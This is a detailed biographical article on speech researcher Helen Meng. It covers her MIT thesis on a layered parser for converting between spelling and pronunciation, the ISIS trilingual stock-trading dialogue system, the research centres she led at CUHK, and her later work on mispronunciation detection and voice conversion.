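# Helen Meng's career, from speech research at MIT to a professorship in Hong Kong

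## Training at MIT and the doctoral thesis, up to 1998

Helen Meng (蒙美玲) is a speech and language researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK), where she holds the Patrick Huen Wing Ming professorship in systems engineering and engineering management. She also directs the Centre for Perceptual and Interactive Intelligence, a CUHK-led AI research centre, according to *Helen Meng*, an undated Hong Kong Science Park (HKSTP) profile.

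Meng trained in spoken language systems, which let a computer recognise speech, work out what the speaker wants and answer, often aloud. In the early 1990s such a system had four parts. A recogniser turned the sound wave into words. An understanding component derived a meaning that the system could act on, for example by looking up a flight or deleting a file. A language generation component composed the reply, and a synthesiser spoke it. In her doctoral thesis, *Phonological Parsing for Bi-directional Letter-to-Sound / Sound-to-Letter Generation* (1995), Meng explained that conversation worked only within a narrow subject, such as trip planning or the weather.

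All four parts need several kinds of knowledge about language. "Recognize speech" and "wreck a nice beach" sound almost the same, so a recogniser needs the context of the conversation to choose between them. The pronunciation of "unionization" depends on whether the topic is unions or ions. Engineers at the time usually built such knowledge into each part separately, using whatever method suited it. Meng wanted one framework that recognition, understanding and synthesis could share, and in her thesis she tested the idea on a small piece of the problem, single English words.

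Meng earned all three of her degrees at MIT: a bachelor's (S.B.) in 1989, a master's (S.M.) in 1991 and a Ph.D. in electrical engineering and computer science in June 1995. These dates appear in her thesis, and the World Economic Forum's undated profile, *Helen Meng*, also lists three MIT degrees in electrical engineering. She did her doctoral research in the Spoken Language Systems Group of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. Stephanie Seneff and Victor Zue, both research scientists there, supervised her, and she was Seneff's first doctoral student. ARPA, the US defence research agency, funded the work through a contract monitored by the Office of Naval Research, and Apple Computer also provided a grant.

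### From spelling to sound and back

A text-to-speech system will eventually encounter a word that is missing from its dictionary. It then has to work out the pronunciation from the spelling, a task called letter-to-sound generation. A speech recogniser processing an unfamiliar name has the reverse problem, sound-to-letter generation. English spelling makes both tasks difficult. "Gave" rhymes with "brave" but not with "have", and "sch" sounds different in "scheme" and "discharge" because the "s" in "discharge" belongs to the prefix "dis-".

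The most accurate letter-to-sound systems of the period relied on rules that experts wrote by hand. According to figures Meng collected, MITalk, developed at MIT, got between 66% and 77% of words right with its rules. A commercial system, Prose 2000, reached 85% with rules alone and 97% with a 3,000-word dictionary of exceptions. But the rules ran in a fixed order, each rewriting what the last had produced, so anyone adding a rule had to trace its effects on the others. The rules also couldn't be run in reverse to get from sound to spelling, because each rewrite erased the earlier symbol.

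Other researchers let a program learn from examples. NETtalk, a neural network by Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg, took in seven letters at a time and predicted the sound of the middle one. It was right for about 90% of letters, but if each letter of a six-letter word has a 90% chance of being right, the whole word is right only about 53% of the time (0.9 to the sixth power). Meng blamed the narrow window. Stress, for instance, involves several syllables. The first "i" of "finite" is long, but the same vowel in "infinite" is barely pronounced because the stress has moved. She found only one earlier system that converted both spelling to sound and sound to spelling, a pair of neural networks by Simon Lucas and Robert Damper, and it spelled just 23% of words correctly from their sounds.

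### Seven layers

Meng's answer was to describe each word as a parse tree, a branching diagram that breaks the word into smaller and smaller parts. The tree has seven layers, each holding one kind of linguistic knowledge. For "monkey" it looks like this:

| Layer | What it holds | In "monkey" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Word | The whole word | monkey |
| 2. Morphs | Prefixes, roots and suffixes | root "monk", suffix "ey" |
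| 3. Stress | Stressed and unstressed syllables | "monk" stressed, "ey" unstressed |
| 4. Subsyllabic units | Onset (opening consonants), nucleus (vowel), coda (closing consonants) | onset "m", nucleus "o", coda "nk"; nucleus "ey" |
| 5. Broad sound classes | The manner of each sound | nasal, vowel, nasal, stop, vowel |
| 6. Phonemes | The smallest units of sound that distinguish words | /m/, /ʌ/, /ŋ/, /k/, /i/ |
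| 7. Graphemes | The letters that spell each phoneme | m, o, n, k, ey |

The order of the layers matters. By ear, the syllable break in "monkey" could fall before or after the /k/. In the morph layer, which sits above the syllables, the root is "monk", so the /k/ belongs to the first syllable.

The representation is reversible because its bottom two rows hold the phonemes and the letters. A program can start from the letters, build the tree above them and read the pronunciation off row six, or start from the phonemes, build the same kind of tree and read the spelling off row seven. Both directions use the same knowledge in the upper rows.

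### The layered bigrams parser

The program that builds these trees combines hand-written rules with statistics. Meng wrote about 100 rules stating what each unit may contain. One allows a word to consist of an optional prefix, a root and an optional suffix; another lists the spellings of /m/ as "m", "me", "mn", "mb", "mm" and "mp". The group's existing sentence parser, TINA, applied the rules to about 8,000 training words marked for stress and word parts, producing a tree for each. Meng then counted how often each step occurred in the trees and converted the counts into probabilities, which were all the parser needed from then on.

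A bigram is the probability of one item given the item just before it. In "layered bigrams" the item is a whole column of the tree, from the word at the top to a grapheme at the bottom. "Monkey" has five columns, and the one for "k" reads: word, root, stressed syllable, coda, stop, /k/, "k". The probability of adding a new column is

P(column) = P(RS₇ | LH) × ∏ P(RPᵣ₋₁ | RSᵣ, LH), for r = 7, 6, … up to the row where the columns join.

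LH, the "left history", is the complete column to the left. RSᵣ is the unit in row r of the new column, so RS₇ is the new grapheme. RPᵣ₋₁ is the unit directly above RSᵣ. The formula multiplies the probability that the new grapheme follows the previous column by the probability of each step upwards until the new column meets an existing branch.

In "monkey", the step from "n" to "k" is short. The parser predicts "k" from the "n" column, puts /k/ above it and "stop" above that, and then joins the coda that "n" has already opened. The step from "k" to "ey" is longer because "ey" begins a new suffix. The parser must predict /i/, a vowel, a nucleus, an unstressed syllable and a suffix before joining the tree at the word level. Each of those predictions depends on the full "k" column, so knowledge about roots and stress affects the choice of a single letter or sound.

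The calculation leaves out everything to the left of the previous column. This keeps the number of probabilities manageable, but it also means the parser can produce a long word with no stressed syllables. Meng suggested adding filters to catch such cases.

To pronounce a new word, the parser started a candidate tree for every grapheme that could begin the spelling. It then repeatedly took the best-scoring candidate, extended it to the right with every grapheme that could come next, and returned the results to the list. Ranking candidates by raw probability would always have favored short ones, because longer ones multiply more probabilities together. Meng therefore reduced the weight of older evidence at each step, setting the new score to 0.95 times the old score plus 0.05 times the log-probability of the new column. This shortcut took little computation, but the first tree to reach the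 end of the word was not necessarily the most probable, so the parser collected up to 30 finished trees and ranked them again by their true probability.

### How well it worked

Hunnicutt, Meng and colleagues published an early version of the work in 1993, two years before Meng received her doctorate. Their paper, *Reversible letter-to-sound sound-to-letter generation based on parsing word morphology*, reported 69.3% of words correct from spelling to sound but had no formal results yet for sound to spelling. The thesis reports results for both directions.

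The test material was the 10,000 most frequent words of the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English, minus some function words and abbreviations. Meng set aside every tenth word for a final test and every tenth of the remaining words as a development set for comparing versions of the system. Each word had one reference pronunciation, and any departure from it counted as an error.

The scores in the thesis's abstract come from the development set. The parser produced no tree for 6% of words when converting letters to sounds and 5% when converting sounds to letters. Of the words it could parse, it pronounced 71.8% correctly, with 92.5% of phonemes right, and spelled 55.8% correctly, with 89.4% of letters right. Over all words, including those it could not parse, it pronounced 67.5% and spelled 52.9% correctly. The final test set gives the fairest measure because it was not used to choose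 the best version. On that set, the figures were 65.0% and 51.0%.

The pronunciation result did not beat the 85% of Prose 2000. The spelling result was more than double the 23% of Lucas and Damper, though their networks had learned from only 2,000 words. Neither comparison is exact, because every group used its own word list. Many of the spelling errors were near misses, such as "viscossity" and "balence". With all seven layers in place, the right pronunciation was among the parser's top five candidates for 86.2% of the words it could parse, so much of the difficulty was in ranking the candidates rather than finding them.

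To test whether the layers were useful, Meng removed them one at a time and in groups, retraining the parser after each change. She then tested letter-to-sound generation again, this time counting parse failures as errors.

| Layers removed | Words correct | Words parsed | Number of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 94.4% | 32,700 |
| Morphs | 60.4% | 95.7% | 24,700 |
| Stress | 57.4% | 95.0% | 24,000 |
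| Broad classes | 67.5% | 93.9% | 32,000 |
| Morphs, stress, broad classes | 56.4% | 96.1% | 17,300 |
| Morphs, stress, subsyllabic units, broad classes | 51.1% | 97.1% | 14,800 |

Of the layers Meng removed one at a time, stress was the most valuable. The broad-class layer made results worse. A phoneme already determines its class (/m/ is always a nasal), so the layer added no information, and Meng suspected that it blurred differences between individual sounds. She left it out of all later experiments, so the thesis's main scores come from a six-layer system, although the thesis is known for its seven layers.

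She also built a competing system with no linguistic layers. It cut spellings into fragments of up to six letters, stored the most likely pronunciation of each fragment, and looked for the best chain of fragments to cover a new word. This simpler system got 69.1% of words right, slightly more than the layered parser's 67.5%. But the layered parser needed only about 32,000 stored numbers to work in both directions, while the simpler system needed 693,300 to work in one.

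The remaining words had no parse at all, nearly always because they needed a step that had never occurred in training and so had a probability of zero. Compounds such as "typewriter" failed at the join between their two halves, and "Lloyd" failed because no training word began with a double "l". Meng added a second, "robust" parser that ran when the first one failed. It could end one word and start another in mid-spelling, skip one letter of a double, or ignore the lower rows of the previous column when predicting the next grapheme. Each of these departures from the normal rules carried a penalty.

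With the robust parser, the system produced an output for every word, and accuracy on the final test set rose to 66.3% for pronunciation and 52.0% for spelling. The gain was small because the newly covered words were hard. On the development set, the system gave the right pronunciation for only 28% of them. In one error, the parser split "Charlie" into two words, the second of which rhymed with "tie". The change raised the layered system's accuracy on the development set to 69.2%, matching the much larger system it was compared with.

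In a last experiment, Meng tested whether she could extend the tree beyond spelling and phonemes. She added a layer of phones, the sounds people actually produce, and trained the parser on recordings of 362 speakers reading the same two sentences. The parser learned regularities that phoneticians had until then written out as rules. In "had your", for example, 170 of the speakers turned the "d" into a "j" sound, and 96% of the time they then dropped the "y". Two sentences are very little data, and Meng presented the work as a pilot study.

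These scores are now out of date. CUHK's *Training AI to Understand Human Language* (2022) notes that deep learning has since improved speech recognition and synthesis, to human level in some conditions.

### 1995 to 1998

After her doctorate, Meng stayed at MIT as a research scientist, according to CUHK. One line of her work in 1996 continued the thesis. *ANGIE* (Seneff, Lau and Meng, 1996) described a new system that again analysed words in layers, with either letters or phones in the bottom row, and applied it to speech recognition as well as spelling. Seneff (1998) was still developing ANGIE, by then in combination with TINA, which worked downwards from the sentence while ANGIE worked upwards from sounds or letters to the word.

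Meng's other line of research was a complete spoken language system. *WHEELS* (Meng, Busayapongchai and colleagues, 1996) describes a program that searched about 5,000 used-car advertisements from an Atlanta newspaper. A BellSouth company funded the work. The program had the four parts of the textbook design: a recogniser called SUMMIT transcribed the request, TINA extracted its meaning, a component called GENESIS worded the reply, and a synthesiser spoke it while the matching cars appeared in a table on a screen.

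The system used an electronic form to manage the conversation. It entered whatever the user had said into the form's slots (make, model, price, year, mileage), searched the database using the filled slots, and asked about one that was still empty. In one sample dialogue, a user asks for Honda Civics and the system reports 49. A price limit cuts them to 37, a range of years to 29 and a mileage limit to 9, and the user then asks for the cheapest. *A form-based dialogue manager for spoken language applications* (Goddeau, Meng and colleagues, 1996) describes the method in general terms. Dialogue systems of the time commonly moved through a fixed sequence of states. With a form, the user could ignore a question and say something else, and the system would still use what they said.

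To train WHEELS, BellSouth set it up in two Florida shopping malls in the autumn of 1995 and recorded more than 14,000 utterances from about 600 people. A human operator typed in what the shoppers said, so these sessions did not test the recogniser. In a later test on about 1,200 utterances kept out of the training data, the recogniser, SUMMIT, got 67.4% of words right with a standard language model and 69.3% with a new one that Meng and colleagues derived partly from grammar rules. The new language model had learned which car models belong to which makes, so it rated "Ford Taurus" as more likely than "Ford Civic". The grammar could not handle about 12% of the collected sentences, some of them because shoppers were playing with the machine, such as one who offered "three or four pennies".

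Meng's move to Hong Kong grew out of a side project, a study called *Made By Hong Kong* that MIT's Industrial Performance Center invited her to join. The team interviewed industrialists and scholars about the future of technology in the territory, including Charles Kao, who had led CUHK as vice-chancellor. A CUHK article is the only source that dates Meng's trip to 1997, and it is inconsistent about the timing, describing Kao both as the former vice-chancellor and as the vice-chancellor at the time. By the article's account, the interviews persuaded Meng that Hong Kong was the place to study speech, with two written languages, three spoken ones and a wide range of English accents. She joined CUHK in 1998, according to her undated department biography, *Prof. MENG, Mei Ling, Helen 蒙 美 玲 教授*.

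## The laboratory and joint research centres in Hong Kong, 1998 to 2013

At CUHK, Meng worked in the Department of Systems Engineering and Engineering Management (SEEM). Systems engineers design large systems in which people, machines and information have to work together, such as supply chains or trading platforms, and engineering managers run them. Speech research is more often done in electronic engineering or computer science departments. In 1999 Meng set up the Human-Computer Communications Laboratory (HCCL) within SEEM. Its stated mission is to study how to design interfaces to information so that people can complete their tasks. Speech is one such interface, which is why the research fits in SEEM. The laboratory also researches intelligent agents, mobile computing and e-learning.

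Hong Kong's languages made a spoken language system harder to build. People there speak Cantonese, Putonghua (Mandarin) and English, and write Chinese and English. Cantonese and Putonghua speakers may not understand each other's speech, but they can communicate in writing because both use standard written Chinese. A system for the city therefore needs to recognise and speak three languages but understand text in only two. Some speakers also mix languages within a sentence. Researchers at the University of Hong Kong were already developing software for mixed speech, according to Computerworld's *Voice software recognizes multiple languages* (2000). Meng's group used a simpler method in its trilingual system, which had the user select a language before each request.

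### ISIS, a trilingual stockbroker

The system was ISIS, short for Intelligent Speech for Information Systems. Meng, Wong and colleagues (2001), in *ISIS*, compared it to a virtual stockbroker. It gave real-time share prices and news from a Reuters satellite feed and let users trade in a simulated portfolio. The team chose finance partly because it was difficult, since requests are full of numbers and new companies keep joining the stock exchange. CUHK's *Project ISIS* page claims it was the first trilingual "mixed-initiative" system for Hong Kong's languages, meaning that either the user or the computer could steer the conversation.

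ISIS used a ready-made English recogniser, and the team built preliminary recognisers for Cantonese and Putonghua. The Chinese recognisers modelled the two parts of a syllable, the initial (the opening consonant) and the final (the rest). The first pass mapped out the syllables that the recording might contain, and the second used a language model to find the most likely words among them.

Written Chinese has no spaces, so ISIS next split the Chinese text into words using a 1,100-word list. Parallel Chinese and English grammars then converted requests in either language into the same set of concepts, such as stock name and price. In a request such as "Buy HSBC, three hundred lots, at a hundred and five per share", either number could in principle be a stock code, a price or a quantity, so ISIS applied rules about the words on each side to tell them apart.

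ISIS used ten belief networks to work out what the user wanted. Each network covered one goal, such as getting a price, reading news or buying shares, and used the concepts in the request to calculate the probability that the user had that goal. If all ten gave a negative result, ISIS rejected the request as outside its subject. The dialogue manager used the electronic form from WHEELS, the used-car system Meng had worked on at MIT, so ISIS could fill in details missing from a request with those from an earlier one.

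Any attempt to buy, sell or look at a portfolio triggered an identity check. ISIS gave the user a string of digits to read aloud and calculated this ratio:

P(recording | claimed speaker) / P(recording | other speakers)

ISIS divided a score from a statistical model of the claimed person's voice by a score from a background model of other people's voices. It accepted the user if the ratio passed a preset threshold.

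The team used Festival, a ready-made synthesiser, for the English replies and its own CU VOCAL for the Cantonese ones. CU VOCAL joined recorded units of speech. Because a sound changes with its neighbours, CU VOCAL selected units with compatible sounds on either side of each join. It could speak any Cantonese text, but the Putonghua version worked only for stock-market replies.

These components ran on different computers, some under Unix and others under Windows NT. In an early version of ISIS, one central program controlled the flow of data between the components. *ISIS*, a second 2001 paper by Meng, Chan and colleagues, describes a later version without that program. Each component passed its results directly to the next, so a fault in one place would not immediately stop the whole system.

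### Learning a company's name

The Mass Transit Railway Corporation had recently joined the Hong Kong stock exchange. Reuters listed it as "MTR Corporation", people in Hong Kong called it "MTR", and ISIS had neither name in its vocabulary.

In the team's example, a user types a request for the real-time price of MTR. The parser infers from the surrounding words that the unknown word is probably a stock name. The dialogue manager then searches the Reuters listings for similar letter strings and shows the closest matches, including MTR Corporation, Matrix Holdings and YGM Trading. The user gives the code for the first, 0066. ISIS displays the price and asks whether the user generally refers to MTR Corporation as MTR. When the user says yes, ISIS adds two rules to its grammar, one accepting "MTR" as a stock name and the other "0066" as a stock code. The user can then ask for news of MTR in the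 ordinary way.

ISIS learned names only as text. The user typed "MTR" because recognising an unknown word from its sound was, as Meng and colleagues put it, "a research problem in and of itself". In a later example, the user speaks the name of another newly listed company, Artel, and the recogniser transcribes it correctly. But Meng, Ching and colleagues (2002), in *ISIS*, added that they had still not addressed how to recognise unknown words.

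The 2002 version also accepted mouse clicks. A user could click on Artel's stock code instead of reading it out, and the team had begun to combine clicks with speech. For example, a user could ask for the transaction details of "these two stocks" and click on two rows of a table. ISIS collected every click during the sentence and for three seconds afterwards, and added the contents of the chosen rows to the end of the transcribed request.

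### Handing over an order and coming back to it

When an order could not be filled at the market price, such as an order at 89 dollars when the price was 95, ISIS gave it to software agents, programs that kept working in the background while the user did something else. Users could also ask directly for an alert, for instance when shares in Cheung Kong Holdings rose to 92 dollars.

Meng and colleagues traced one order through the system. At 2 pm on 2 August 2001, a user asks to buy three lots of HSBC at 89 dollars a share. The market price is 95, so the dialogue manager sends the order to a program called the Requester agent. The Requester passes it to the Facilitator, which keeps a register of all the agents and stores the request. A third program, the Alert agent, checks the Reuters feed against the stored requests. At 3.37 pm the price reaches 89, and the Alert agent sends a message back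 through the Facilitator and the Requester to the dialogue manager.

By that time the user may be asking about something else. To keep the two matters separate, the dialogue manager held one list for the conversation so far and another for waiting alerts. Meng and colleagues illustrated the switch with another HSBC order, for three lots at 98 dollars. The alert arrives just after the user has asked for news of Cheung Kong and ISIS has replied that there is none. ISIS announces the alert, and the user can say "HSBC" to deal with the order now or carry on.

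The user says "HSBC". The word alone expresses no goal, so the understanding component labels it as outside the subject. But the dialogue manager has a record of a waiting HSBC alert and matches the word to it. It saves the Cheung Kong request, brings the order into the conversation and prompts the user to confirm. The user says yes, and the simulated purchase goes through. When the user then says "Let's go back", ISIS restores the saved request and repeats that there is no news of Cheung Kong. The dialogue manager also marks the order's entries so that later requests in the main conversation cannot inherit details from it.

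The 2001 and 2002 papers report measurements of only one part of ISIS, the detector that found where speech started and stopped. It replaced a button that users had to press while talking. When the sound grew loud enough, the detector looked for either a regular vibration, as in vowels, or the rapid fluctuation typical of hissing sounds such as /s/. It marked the end of speech after half a second without regular vibration, or when the loudness fell below a threshold.

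Meng and colleagues tested the detector on ten minutes of Cantonese recorded in an office, with the correct boundaries marked by hand. It placed 98% of the boundaries within 0.017 seconds of the marks. With noise added at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, it placed 85% within 0.024 seconds. The team concluded that the detector was good enough for an office. The three papers explain how ISIS worked, but none gives a word accuracy for the recognisers or reports how often users completed a task.

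### Joint centres with Microsoft and Tsinghua

ISIS was a joint project. The paper by Meng and colleagues had 16 authors, five of whom worked at Peking University, and a centre shared by the two universities funded the research. From 2005, Meng led a series of more formal partnerships.

CUHK and Microsoft Research Asia inaugurated the Microsoft-CUHK Joint Laboratory for Human-Centric Computing and Interface Technologies on 4 May 2005, according to CUHK's *Newsletter No. 260*. Meng said it aimed to make computers easier to use by imitating the ways people communicate. China Education and Research Network's *HK Establishes Laboratory to Develop Human-centric Technology* (2005) reported that computers would be able to "see" users, "hear" their speech and "sense" gestures and touch. The South China Morning Post's *Digital help for the impaired* emphasised a more specific use, giving internet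 access to people whose physical impairments kept them from using computers.

China's Ministry of Education made the laboratory a Key Laboratory in 2008. In a 2009 release, CUHK called this "national status", and its vice-chancellor, Lawrence Lau, said the laboratory now came under the ministry's management. The ministry had already chosen five joint Key Laboratories with Microsoft Research Asia in November 2004, including one at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, according to a laboratory profile hosted by Kent State University. They were meant to do basic research in computer science together and to train young researchers. Meng was co-director of the CUHK laboratory. CUHK also listed two co-managing directors, Hsiao-Wuen Hon of Microsoft Research Asia and the dean of engineering, Peter Yum.

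The second partnership was with Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen, the mainland city just across the border. CUHK's *Annual Report 2006–07* dates the inauguration of the Joint Research Centre for Media Sciences, Technologies and Systems to 21 November 2006. P. C. Ching, who had worked on ISIS and was by then a pro-vice-chancellor of CUHK, officiated for the university. Meng directed the centre, and its research overlapped heavily with HCCL's. CUHK's *Newsletter No. 290* lists dialogue systems, Putonghua and Cantonese speech synthesis, information retrieval, computer networks and information security among the centre's subjects.

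In 2007 she also helped set up a laboratory for ambient intelligence and multimodal systems at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' institute in Shenzhen, under a joint initiative with CUHK.

### The Stanley Ho centre and the question of who founded what

The CUHK Stanley Ho Big Data Decision Analytics Research Centre followed in 2013, with Meng as founding director. The centre studies the use of large data sets in making decisions, a subject closer to SEEM's traditional concerns than speech is. Meng's publications include a 2015 paper on using mathematical optimisation to plan disaster response in real time. CUHK's staff biographies do not mention an outside partner for the centre.

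Those biographies also differ on how much of this Meng founded. The table compares the version CUHK had online in 2021 with its current, undated one.

| Body | 2021 biography | Current biography |
|---|---|---|
| HCCL (1999) | "established" | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft-CUHK laboratory (2005) | "founded"; Director | "Founding Director" |
| Tsinghua-CUHK centre (2006) | "founded" | "founded"; Director |
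| Shenzhen ambient intelligence laboratory (2007) | "helped establish" | Not mentioned |
| Stanley Ho centre (2013) | "established"; Founding Director | "helped establish"; Founding Director |

HCCL is the body that Meng most clearly founded. According to reports from the time, the institutions involved jointly created the Microsoft and Tsinghua bodies, so "founded" probably means there that Meng led the work on CUHK's side. For the Stanley Ho centre, "helped establish" is safer, since CUHK now uses that wording.

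The Human-Computer Communications Laboratory (HCCL) is still active. Its *Publications* list has year headings up to 2026 and includes conference papers from November 2024. Other papers from 2024 cover learners' pronunciation and voice conversion, which became major subjects for the laboratory. The status of the CUHK MoE-Microsoft Key Laboratory is less clear. In an October 2024 archive copy of its website, the newest item under "Recent News and Events" is from January 2021.

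The Tsinghua partnership continued at least as a working relationship. Meng was still publishing in 2024 with Zhiyong Wu, a speech researcher at Tsinghua's Shenzhen campus, although joint papers do not prove that the centre still operates. The only sign that the Stanley Ho centre is still active is Meng's title in the current biography. Her newer base is the Centre for Perceptual and Interactive Intelligence (CPII), which CUHK set up in 2020, according to InnoHK, the government programme that funds it.

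### Associate dean and department chairman

Meng held two administrative posts while building these centres. She became Associate Dean (Research) of the Faculty of Engineering in 2006, the year the faculty opened its centre with Tsinghua, and served until 2010. CUHK's 2009 release about the Key Laboratory also gives her that title. She chaired SEEM from 2012 to 2018, and the Stanley Ho centre opened during that time. The dates of the chairmanship come only from the staff biographies.

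## Speech research, journal editing and fellowships, to 2019

During the 2010s, Meng's laboratory, HCCL, worked on two problems narrower than building a complete system such as ISIS: detecting a language learner's pronunciation mistakes, and voice conversion, which makes a recording sound like another speaker without changing the words. A teaching program could combine the two by playing back a corrected sentence in a voice like the learner's own.

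### Finding a learner's mistakes

Cantonese has no "th" sound, so a Cantonese speaker reading the English word "three" may say "free". A teaching program has to identify the first sound as wrong (detection) and report that the learner said /f/ instead of /θ/ (diagnosis). An ordinary speech recogniser is poorly suited to this because it is designed to find the intended word despite an accent. If a learner said "I have free sisters", it would probably write "three" and miss the mistake.

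One established solution was the extended recognition network. For each word in an exercise, the program stored the standard pronunciation and the mistakes that learners were likely to make. The list for "three" might include "free", "tree" and "sree". The recogniser picked the entry that best matched the recording, and the program compared that entry with the standard one. But if a learner said "dree" and the list didn't include it, the recogniser picked a wrong entry, however well it modelled the sounds of English.

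In *The use of DBN-HMMs for mispronunciation detection and diagnosis in L2 English*, Qian, Meng and Soong (2012) compared the older statistical models of speech sounds with a deep belief network, a neural network whose layers first learn from recordings without labels. They also tried training the network on extra unlabelled speech from the learners in the test. In *A Two-Pass Framework of Mispronunciation Detection and Diagnosis for Computer-Aided Pronunciation Training*, Qian, Meng and Soong (2016) removed the need to predict errors before detecting them. They supplemented the model of each expected phoneme with "antiphones", which stand for other sounds, and a general "filler" model. If the start of "three" matched one of these better than /θ/, the program could mark an error that had not been predicted.

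Li, Qian and Meng (2017), in *Mispronunciation Detection and Diagnosis in L2 English Speech Using Multi-Distribution Deep Neural Networks*, combined detection and diagnosis in a single network. For each instant of the recording, the network receives three kinds of information:

- measurements of the sound around that instant
- the letters that the learner is supposed to be reading
- the phonemes of the standard pronunciation

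The sound measurements are continuous numbers, while the letters and phonemes are coded as zeros and ones. The network is called "multi-distribution" because each kind of input requires different statistical assumptions.

The network outputs probabilities for the sounds the learner may have made. A search then finds the most likely sequence of sounds for the whole recording, and any sound can appear in it. For the learner who says "free" instead of "three", the standard sequence is /θ/, /r/, /i/ and the recognised one should be /f/, /r/, /i/. The program lines up the two sequences and reports that the first sounds differ.

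The letters and standard phonemes help because learners' mistakes follow patterns. Some come from the learner's first language, such as /f/ for /θ/, and others come from spelling, such as pronouncing the "b" in "debt". The network can learn both kinds from examples, without hand-written rules. However, giving it the expected sounds may make it report them even when the learner said something else.

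The learner recordings came from CU-CHLOE, a CUHK collection of English read aloud by 100 Cantonese and 110 Mandarin speakers. Li and colleagues compared the new network with an older method, an extended recognition network. Both used deep neural networks to model sounds, so the older method was not at a disadvantage in that respect.

| Measure | Extended recognition network | New network |
|---|---|---|
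| Errors in recognising the sounds | 16.8% | 11.1% |
| Correct sounds marked as wrong | 11.0% | 4.6% |
| Wrong sounds accepted as correct | 43.6% | 30.5% |
| Detected mistakes given the wrong diagnosis | 32.3% | 13.5% |

The last two rows together show that, out of 100 mispronounced sounds, the new network detected about 70 and correctly diagnosed about 60 of those. The older method detected about 56 and correctly diagnosed about 38.

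False alarms matter at least as much to a learner, and their number depends on how often the learner is right. If a learner gets 900 sounds right and 100 wrong, the older method would, at these rates, raise 99 false alarms and catch 56 mistakes, so most of its corrections would be wrong. The new network would raise about 41 false alarms and catch about 70 mistakes, which is a large improvement, but more than a third of its corrections would still be wrong.

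The network also required each moment of the recording to be matched to a letter and phoneme. Leung, Liu and Meng (2019) removed this requirement in *CNN-RNN-CTC Based End-to-End Mispronunciation Detection and Diagnosis*. Their system produced a sequence of sounds from the recording without using letters, standard phonemes or any alignment between them. Newer systems commonly start from large speech models already trained on many hours of unlabelled recordings, so the 2017 design is now historical.

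### Changing the voice and keeping the words

The usual way to build a voice converter was to have two people record the same sentences. A program matched each short slice of the first person's speech to the corresponding slice of the second's, and a network learned to turn one into the other. These parallel recordings are expensive to collect, and the matching introduces errors because people speak at different speeds. The converter also works for only one source speaker.

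In *Phonetic Posteriorgrams for Many-to-One Voice Conversion Without Parallel Data Training*, Sun, Li and colleagues avoided parallel recordings by using an intermediate description to link the two voices. They took the idea from researchers who had used sensors to track speakers' mouth movements, on the theory that people make much the same movements when they say the same thing. Sensor data is expensive too, so Sun and colleagues used the output of a speech recogniser instead.

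That output is a phonetic posteriorgram, a table that gives the probability of each speech sound at each instant. One column of the table is

Pₜ = ( p(1 | Xₜ), p(2 | Xₜ), …, p(C | Xₜ) )

where Xₜ is the set of sound measurements at instant t and C is the number of sound classes. In the middle of the "k" in "case", for example, the column might give most of the probability to /k/, a little to /g/ and almost none to any vowel. Sun and colleagues used 131 classes, each smaller than a phoneme, and computed a new column every five milliseconds.

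Because the recogniser has learned from many speakers, its table should look much the same whoever is talking. It keeps what the person said and drops most of what identifies the voice. The method then has three stages:

1. Train the recogniser on recordings of many people. Sun and colleagues used TIMIT, a standard collection of American English.
2. Run the target speaker's recordings through the recogniser, and train a second network to turn the resulting tables back into the target's speech.
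3. Run the source speaker's recording through the same recogniser, and give its table to the second network, which produces the same words in the target's voice.

The second stage is where the need for matching sentences disappears. Each of the target's recordings supplies both halves of a training example, the table and the sound it came from, and the two are already aligned in time. The network adjusts itself to minimise

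Σₜ ‖Yₜ(network) − Yₜ(target)‖²

which is the total squared difference between the spectrum it produces and the target's real one. The source speaker plays no part in training, so in principle the finished converter works for anyone. This is what "many-to-one" in the title means.

The network converts only the spectrum, which carries much of a voice's character. A simple formula adjusts the pitch so that its average and spread match the target speaker's. The converter copies a third component, the noisy, breathy part of the sound, from the source. A program called a vocoder then combines the three into a waveform.

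Sun and colleagues tested converting one man's voice to another man's and to a woman's. Their comparison system used the same type of network but learned from parallel recordings. By a standard measure of distance between the converted and real spectra, the two systems performed about equally well, and neither improved much with more than 60 training sentences.

Human listeners preferred the new method. Twenty-one people rated ten converted sentences for naturalness and clarity on a five-point scale, where 3 meant fair and 4 meant good. The new method averaged 3.87 and the parallel one 3.20. In a second test, listeners compared both versions with a real recording of the target speaker and could choose the closer match or neither. They chose the new method more often for both the male and the female target. Sun and colleagues suggested that it did better because it avoided alignment errors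 and because the source speaker's voice did not interfere with training.

This result was notable because earlier methods without parallel recordings had generally done worse than those with them. But both tests used the same man as the source speaker. The converter had not been trained on his speech, which supports the claim that it works for new speakers, but one person is weak evidence that it works for "any" speaker.

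The list of awards in Meng's CUHK biography includes a 2016 Best Paper Award from the IEEE International Conference on Multimedia and Expo (ICME) but does not say which paper won. The voice conversion paper is the likely winner, though this is unconfirmed without a notice from the conference. The paper is among the biography's selected publications, and Sun and colleagues posted their audio samples on a website named after the 2016 conference.

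Researchers elsewhere took up the method. Lian, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *ARVC*, reported that posteriorgram systems generally gave promising results, but noticed that some of the converted speech did not change smoothly from one moment to the next, which made it sound worse. They proposed a system that uses its own earlier output as it generates each new piece of speech.

Meng's group also changed its approach. *Any-to-Many Voice Conversion With Location-Relative Sequence-to-Sequence Modeling* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2021) used "bottle-neck" features, taken from inside a phoneme recogniser, instead of the recogniser's final probabilities. The system could convert any speaker's voice into several target voices instead of one. Many current converters need only a few seconds of the target's speech, whereas the 2016 listening test used 100 training sentences. They often still separate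 what a person says from how the voice sounds, as Sun and colleagues did.

### Editor-in-chief, 2009 to 2011

Meng was editor-in-chief of *IEEE Transactions on Audio, Speech, and Language Processing*, the journal for those subjects published by the Signal Processing Society of IEEE, the world's largest professional organisation for engineers. A journal's editor-in-chief plans special issues, decides what kinds of work to encourage, and organises the researchers, mostly volunteers, who handle and review individual papers. The job was substantial, as the journal published eight issues totalling more than 1,600 pages in 2009, according to dblp's *IEEE Transactions on Audio, Speech & Language Processing, Volume 17*.

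CUHK's biography gives no dates for the post. Deng (2012), who began a three-year term in January 2012, thanked Meng in *Inaugural Editorial* for "three years of her outstanding work", so her term ran from 2009 to 2011. Meng's *Farewell Editorial* appeared in the same issue. A notice from the IEEE Signal Processing Society (2014) confirms that Li Deng, a Microsoft researcher, had held the post since 2012.

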